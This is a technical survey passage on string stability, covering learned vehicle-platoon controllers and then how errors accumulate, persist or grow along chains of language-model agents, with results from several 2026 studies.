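This limit matters because the correction feeds back on itself. It changes the vehicle's motion, which changes the network's input, which changes the correction. Let $x$ be the vehicle's state, measured from its target, and $\delta$ the disturbance that the estimator fails to cancel. If $\gamma_d$ is the highest gain from disturbances to the state under the conventional controller, then

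$$\|x\| \le \gamma_d\,(\|\mu\| + \|\delta\|), \qquad \|\mu\| \le \gamma_m\,(\|x\| + \|\delta\|).$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

$$\|x\| \le \frac{\gamma_d\,(1+\gamma_m)}{1-\gamma_d\gamma_m}\,\|\delta\|,$$

provided that $\gamma_d\gamma_m < 1$. With $\gamma_d = 4$ and $\gamma_m = 0.1$, for example, the state has at most 7.3 times the size of the remaining disturbance. Control engineers call this a small-gain condition, because each trip round the loop has to shrink the effect.

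String stability requires a stricter condition, because each vehicle's correction disturbs the vehicles behind it. Delgado and colleagues first prove that the conventional controller limits the total effect of these disturbances. Its link gain approaches 1 only for very slow swings, and at those frequencies a disturbance on any one vehicle has very little effect on the cars behind. The effect of a disturbance $m$ vehicles ahead therefore falls at least as fast as $1/m^{1.5}$. The sum of $1/m^{1.5}$ over any number of vehicles stays below 2.62, so the total effect is bounded however long the platoon is. If $\gamma_m$ is small enough relative to this bound, the platoon stays string stable with the learned correction.

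The proof assumes that disturbances have finite energy, which excludes noise that never stops. It also ignores motor and brake limits, so it doesn't cover hard braking. It bounds the energy of the signals, but their peaks can still grow.

This is the only design in this section tested outside simulation. Delgado and colleagues drove three vehicles of about 4 kilograms each, one leader and two followers, around a track with a time gap of 1 second. The table gives the root-mean-square spacing errors over the test.

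| Controller | First follower | Second follower | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.217 m | 0.136 m | 0.63 |
| With learned correction | 0.128 m | 0.119 m | 0.93 |

The learned correction reduced the error by 41 percent for the first follower but only 12 percent for the second, so the error now shrinks much less from one follower to the next. If the error kept shrinking by the same ratio with each controller, a third follower would have a larger error with the correction (0.111 metres) than with the conventional controller (0.085 metres).

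They may not continue, since each vehicle's own disturbances contribute to its error, and a ratio between two followers isn't a true link gain. Still, the pattern resembles the trade-off that Seiler and colleagues describe, in which holding the first follower closer to the leader passes more of the remaining error backwards. An average over the two followers would show only the improvement. Delgado and colleagues don't report the values of $\gamma_d$ and $\gamma_m$ for these vehicles, so the test is stronger evidence for better tracking than for string stability.

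### Certificates for neural networks

The two previous designs restrict what the neural network can do. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* lets a neural network control the acceleration and then tries to prove that the result is string stable. It uses essentially Besselink and Johansson's definition of disturbance string stability, applied to systems that update in steps.

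The proof relies on a certificate, a function $V_i$ for each agent that is zero at the target state and larger the further the agent is from it. The certificate must satisfy

$$V_i(\text{next step}) \le \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\,V_j(\text{now}) + \psi\,|d_i|, \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} \le 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where the sums cover agent $i$ and its neighbours, $d_i$ is the outside disturbance on agent $i$, and $\psi$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive constants. This is a form of the row test from the previous section. Without disturbances, the largest $V_i$ in the group shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every step. With them, it eventually falls to at most $\psi/\varepsilon$ times the largest disturbance, regardless of the number of agents. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for instance, disturbances can build up to at most 20 times their effect in a single step.

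Finding suitable functions by hand would be very hard, so a program trains them as neural networks, together with the controller. A penalty keeps the controller close to the original policy. A verification tool then searches the whole permitted range of states for any that violate the conditions. If it finds one, the program adds that state and similar ones to the training data and trains again. The platoon example needed two rounds, and a small power grid needed six.

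The table shows the largest ratio between the energies of neighbouring vehicles' speed errors in a simulated platoon, for disturbances with a period of 15 seconds.

| Controller | Disturbance of 4 m/s | Disturbance of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original learned policy | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| Earlier certificate method | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
| New method | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

The improvement is large for the stronger disturbance, which the earlier certificate method amplifies. That method does damp the weaker one. But a gain of 0.9932 is only just below 1, and if every link had this gain, 71 percent of the swing would remain after 50 links. The table also covers only one frequency, so the evidence for other disturbances comes mainly from the proof.

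That proof covers a limited range of states and disturbances. The program uses a model of the vehicles' dynamics learned from data, so the conditions include a margin for the model's errors. To calculate that margin, the designer has to know in advance how sharply the real vehicles can respond to a change in state, and the guarantee fails if the designer's estimate of this is too low.

A lasting change of speed causes a further difficulty. Suppose the leader settles 1 m/s below the planned speed. Identical followers must all settle at the same speed as the leader, with the same gaps. If they share a certificate, they all have the same $V$, but the conditions require that value to shrink at every step, which is impossible once the cars have settled. Giving each car its own certificate avoids the contradiction in a short platoon, but not in one of unlimited length. For identical cars, the method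 seems to need some restriction on lasting speed changes. The simulations use regular swings and temporary disturbances, so they don't show whether it does.

Training and verifying everything from scratch for 50 vehicles exceeded the four-hour limit. When vehicles in equivalent positions shared a certificate, the process took about 18 minutes, the same as for ten vehicles.

### One car that absorbs the waves

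All these methods force the learned controller to damp disturbances. In *Emergent Cooperative Driving Strategies for Stop-and-Go Wave Mitigation*, Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025) report a case in which agents learned to do so without being rewarded for it. The researchers simulated 15 to 25 cars on a 220-metre ring road, modelled on a well-known experiment in which 22 human drivers produced a traffic jam without any external cause.

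The reward has terms for a speed near 10 m/s, a suitable gap and safe distances, but none for damping waves. During training, however, random cars braked hard for up to three seconds and the distance measurements were noisy, so the agents had plenty of opportunity to learn what happens after a disturbance.

After training, almost all the cars followed at close to the smallest safe gap, while one left a very large gap ahead. This "buffer" car could absorb a slowdown ahead without braking much. All the cars used the same policy, so they behaved differently only because their situations differed. Apparently the policy didn't make a car close a gap once it had become very large.

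It's less certain that this counts as learned cooperation, because the length of a ring is fixed, so if most cars bunch up, a gap has to open elsewhere. The study presents the pattern as typical but doesn't report how often it appeared.

The benefits of this pattern are easier to establish. Korbmacher and colleagues tested it in a standard car-following model with 20 cars and no learning. When every car had a time gap of 1 second, a stop-and-go wave formed and the average speed was 3.66 m/s. When one car had a gap of 4 seconds and the rest had 0.84 seconds, which leaves the average gap unchanged, the wave disappeared and the average speed rose to 4.06 m/s.

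They also show why a single buffer works best in a simplified linear model. If $T_n$ is the time gap of car $n$ and $a_n$ is how strongly it reacts to its spacing error, traffic on the ring is stable when

$$\sum_n T_n^2 \ge \sum_n \frac{2}{a_n}.$$

This adds up the classical time-gap condition over all the cars instead of applying it to each one. The average speed is higher when the sum of the time gaps is smaller. Because the condition squares the gaps, one large gap contributes more than several small ones with the same sum, so putting all the extra time into one gap meets the condition with the least loss of speed.

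For ten cars with $a_n = 2$ and a minimum time gap of 0.5 seconds, the squares of their time gaps must add up to at least 10. With equal gaps, every car needs 1 second, for a total of 10 seconds. With one buffer, nine cars can have gaps of 0.5 seconds and the buffer needs $\sqrt{10 - 9 \times 0.25}$, or 2.8 seconds. The total is then 7.3 seconds, which allows a 37 percent higher speed.

This kind of stability is close to head-to-tail attenuation. The cars behind the buffer still amplify a disturbance, and the buffer only has to offset that growth over a full trip around the ring. The longer the line of close followers, the more the buffer has to offset. With 40 cars in the same example, it would need a gap of 5.5 seconds. The last cars before the buffer could still have a rough ride, and an average over the ring wouldn't show it.

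The ring-road results, like most results on learned platoon controllers, come only from simulation. However, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues described in 2025 how they scaled up single-agent reinforcement learning for damping traffic waves to a test on a real highway with 100 automated vehicles.

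## Chains of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text and produces an answer, a plan or a command for a tool. Developers often connect several agents in a chain. For example, one agent looks up figures in a company's accounts, a second calculates ratios, a third writes a report and a fourth reviews it. Each works from what the previous one wrote, much as each car in a platoon responds to the car ahead.

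Papers about such chains often say that errors "amplify", "cascade" or "snowball", but they use these words for at least three different things. Only one of these corresponds to a link gain above 1, as in string instability, and there is very little evidence for it. There is good evidence for the other two.

### Accumulation, persistence and growth

Suppose each of $d$ agents makes a serious mistake with probability $p$, whatever it received. The probability that at least one of them does so is

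$$1 - (1-p)^d.$$

If eight agents are each right 95 percent of the time ($p = 0.05$, $d = 8$), the probability of a faulty result is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34 percent. This probability grows with the number of agents because each one can add a new error. Similarly, in a platoon with link gains of exactly 1 and wind on every car, the total error rises with length although no link amplifies it.

The formula assumes that the agents are equally reliable, that their mistakes are independent, that one mistake spoils the result and that no later agent corrects it. If the agents are copies of one model and always fail on the same questions, the probability of a faulty result could be as low as 5 percent. If mistakes are independent but each agent repairs an inherited error with probability 0.2, the probability is 18 percent after eight agents and never exceeds 20 percent, however long the chain.

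An error persists when an agent passes it on unchanged. If the first agent writes 71.2 instead of 63.1 and the final report also contains 71.2, every link gain is 1. An error grows when it is larger leaving an agent than it was on arrival. If a report of ten extra sales leads an agent to order twenty extra boxes, the link gain is 2.

### A factor of 17 without a chain

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one type of agent team amplifies errors 17.2-fold. The 2026 revision compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. It covers 260 configurations, with up to nine models per benchmark.

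They use two measures of amplification. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level measure uses the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, and it ranges from 4.4 to 17.2. The task-level ratio can't reach that range because a failure rate can't exceed 100 percent. The single agent failed 53.4 percent of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87.

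The last column below is calculated from the average success rates.

| Architecture | Messages per turn | Trace-level factor | Success rate | Failures relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1 |
| Independent agents | 0 | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 0.41 | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 0.39 | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and debate | 0.24 | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

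The factor of 17.2 is for agents that each work on the task alone. They never exchange messages, so an error cannot grow by passing from one agent to the next. A final step joins their answers without comparing them. Agents that debate have a factor of 7.8 but fail slightly less often than a single agent.

The trace-level factor also did not significantly predict success in a regression by Kim and colleagues, either alone (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). In combination with the single agent's success rate, it did (p = 0.022), and higher factors went with worse results on tasks where one agent already did well. However, that result is not significant after the study's own correction for testing many predictors at once. The regression is a weak test in any case, because the factor has only one value per architecture, which makes its effect hard to separate from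 the effects of the architectures' other differences.

### Following an injected error

Researchers can distinguish inherited errors from new ones by inserting a known error and looking for it in later outputs. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, did this with 346 figures in a four-agent chain for financial analysis. They changed dollar amounts in the first agent's output by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In a chain of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents without checks, 60.7 percent of the altered figures remained at the end.

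These errors persisted, but only partly. The "snowball" in the title refers to errors getting harder to spot as raw figures turn into calculations and then prose. In a chain of GPT-4o mini agents, GPT-4o detected 72.0 percent of the errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9 percent in the last agent's. Some of this drop probably reflects errors that had disappeared from the text, since the detection rate of a program that compared the outputs with the correct figures also fell, from 91.9 to 67.1 percent.

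An agent may keep an error that it could correct. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines single handoffs in which the receiver has enough evidence to reject the sender's wrong answer. In some cases, the receiver cites the correct evidence in its written reasoning but still adopts the sender's conclusion.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one false claim, an outdated notice about a data source, through six software frameworks for agent teams. They placed it in the first agent's standing instructions, which probably gave it more authority than an ordinary message. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output repeated or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even in some teams with a reviewer. In the model they fitted to a chain, an agent adopts the claim from its predecessor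 with probability 0.92 per round and drops it with probability 0.005.

The result depended strongly on where the claim entered. In two frameworks where a coordinator directs the other agents, a claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent. When it started with one of the other agents, the adoption rates were 9.7 and 15.9 percent.

Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for early amplification, $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$, where $\beta$ is the probability of adopting the claim, $\delta$ is the probability of dropping it and $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the network's connection matrix. The condition concerns how many agents hold the claim, not the size of the error. It also fails to detect spread along a one-way chain, because $\rho(A)$ is always zero there. The eigenvalue test for learned agents has the same weakness.

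A yes-or-no measure of adoption couldn't show growth along a chain even if it occurred. If the first agent certainly holds the claim, the measure is already 1 for that agent, and no later agent can exceed that.

### A shift with a measurable size

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) comes closest to measuring a link gain. Three agents in turn judged whether voters should recall a Taiwanese official, on a seven-point scale rescaled to run from −1 to +1. All three saw the same official evidence, and the second and third also received the previous agent's judgement and reasons. Only the first agent saw ten social media comments, which mostly favoured recall. The study compared each chain with a matched chain without the comments, in 32 cases and with nine combinations of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

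The table gives the position profiles from this study and from the unchecked financial chain.

| Study | Quantity | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Shift from comments for recall | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.078 | n/a |
| Hsu and colleagues | Shift from comments against recall | 0.066 | 0.058 | 0.047 | n/a |
| Singh and Pawar | Altered figures still present | 96.8% | 92.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |

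The link gains are 0.61 and 0.74 for the comments in favour of recall, and 0.88 and 0.81 for the comments against it. The head-to-tail gain for the favourable comments is 0.46. When all three agents saw the favourable comments, the later shifts were 0.032 larger on average, but they still didn't grow along the chain.

The likely reason is that each agent could form its own view from the evidence. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the inherited judgement differed from the one the receiver gave on the evidence alone. The receiver changed the inherited judgement in 42 percent of these cases, and on average moved about a quarter of the way back to its own. A chain might behave differently if its later agents saw only the previous message, because they could not form their own view from the evidence. The shifts are also averages, so they could hide individual cases in which the shift grew. Three agents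 are too few to show what happens in a long chain.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) also reports shrinking errors, this time for mistakes that the agents made by themselves. In 250 chains of three agents, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27, a ratio of 0.64. But the models seem to have been in the same order in every chain (GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, then Llama 3), since Llama's average score matches the average for the third position to six decimal places. The fall could therefore reflect differences between the models rather than anything that happens along a chain.

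The same study matched individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected or weakened 54.6 percent of the claims, deleted or overcorrected 15.2 percent, and made 7.3 percent worse, meaning less well supported, not further from the truth. That 7.3 percent is the closest these studies come to showing error growth.

### Multiplying the responses of agents

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, apply the logic of link gains most directly. They run the same question with and without an inserted error, and another language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1 in each of four categories. From these pairs, they fit two matrices for each agent. $A_i$ describes how a change in the previous output alters agent $i$'s input, and $M_i$ describes how a change in its input alters its output. For a chain of $n$ agents, an inserted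 change $z$ then leads to a predicted final change of

$$y = M_nA_n \cdots M_2A_2\,M_1A_1\,z.$$

The predictions rank setups well by how strongly they respond to an error. Their average rank correlation with the measured responses was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression directly from the inserted change to the final one. They predict the size of the response much less well, with a mean error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. This seriously limits their use for judging string stability, which depends on whether the product stays bounded as agents join the chain.

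In these experiments, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when every agent with access to the shared input received the error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent did. The large drop mostly reflects many agents seeing the same bad information, so it is a poor measure of how far an error travels.

### What a link gain for text would need

The speed deviations of any two cars in a platoon are in the same units, but agents with different jobs produce different kinds of output, so their errors may have different units. In an example from Singh and Pawar, one agent reports a cost of $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the next agent uses it to calculate a yearly rise of 8.3 percent. If the previous year's figure is right, the cost really fell by about 4 percent. Relative to the true values, the error is 13 percent in the cost and about 300 percent in the yearly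 change. The error has not grown in dollars, so whether this link amplifies it depends on the unit used.

Researchers usually use another language model to judge errors that aren't numerical. Yu and colleagues checked their judge against the combined scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for made-up content. The check didn't cover the earlier scoring method they used for their prediction results.

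Judges can also mistake a correction for an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this in a team of agents that plan a trip. If an agent writes that a teammate wrongly planned five days instead of seven, the sentence contains the false figure, and a judge may count the sentence as a new error. A chain that openly corrects errors could then appear to spread them.

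Repeatability is also missing. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs with the same input can differ. Reusing the random numbers helps less than in a simulated platoon, because once one word differs, the probabilities of all later words change. Researchers can turn off the deliberate randomness, as Yu and colleagues did for their predictions, but then they test only one of the many ways the chain could respond.

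A better test would use paired runs, as for any other chain, but give every agent the same kind of numerical task, such as ordering stock from a supplier. It would also compare undisturbed runs with each other to measure how much they differ without a disturbance. If the extra difference in the disturbed runs consistently grew from agent to agent, that would be good evidence of a link gain above 1.

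### A central checker

In a platoon, data from the leader lets each car respond to something other than its predecessor's error. A checker with reliable data can do something similar for text. Singh and Pawar used a program that compared the agents' figures with reference data. When it ran only after the last agent, 58.4 percent of the altered figures survived, almost as many as with no check. When it ran after every agent and passed corrections on, 16.2 percent survived. This comparison overstates the benefit of frequent checks, because no agent was left to fix the errors flagged by the final check. Still, checking early is worthwhile, since the check after the first agent caught 75.4 percent of the errors and all three checks together caught 76.9 percent.

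The comparison with leader information has limits. The leader's position is correct by definition, because the followers' targets depend on it, but a checker can be wrong. Without reference data, GPT-4o missed 28 percent of the altered figures even in the first agent's output. A coordinator that accepts a false claim can also spread it to the whole team, as happened in tests by Xie and colleagues.

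A checker also ignores errors below its threshold, which was 2 percent for the program in the financial chain. If a chain did amplify errors, small ones would pass the early checks and grow. A leader's broadcast reduces the link gain for disturbances of every size. Giving every agent the original evidence, as Hsu and colleagues did, is closer to such a broadcast than a checker is.

### Newer models

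None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they also checked their predictions on newer models with the web research benchmark. Hsu and colleagues deliberately chose models whose training data ended before the recall votes. Better models should make fewer new errors, which reduces accumulation. With $p = 0.01$ instead of 0.05, the eight-agent chain fails about 8 percent of the time instead of 34 percent.

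What happens to inherited errors is less clear. Stronger models can be better at spotting them. In Singh and Pawar's tests, the detection rate for errors in the first agent's output ranged from 51.4 percent for Llama 3 70B to 87.0 percent for the largest Qwen3.5 model. But the most accurate model that Yu and colleagues tested, a smaller Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, still lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when the error was in the shared input.
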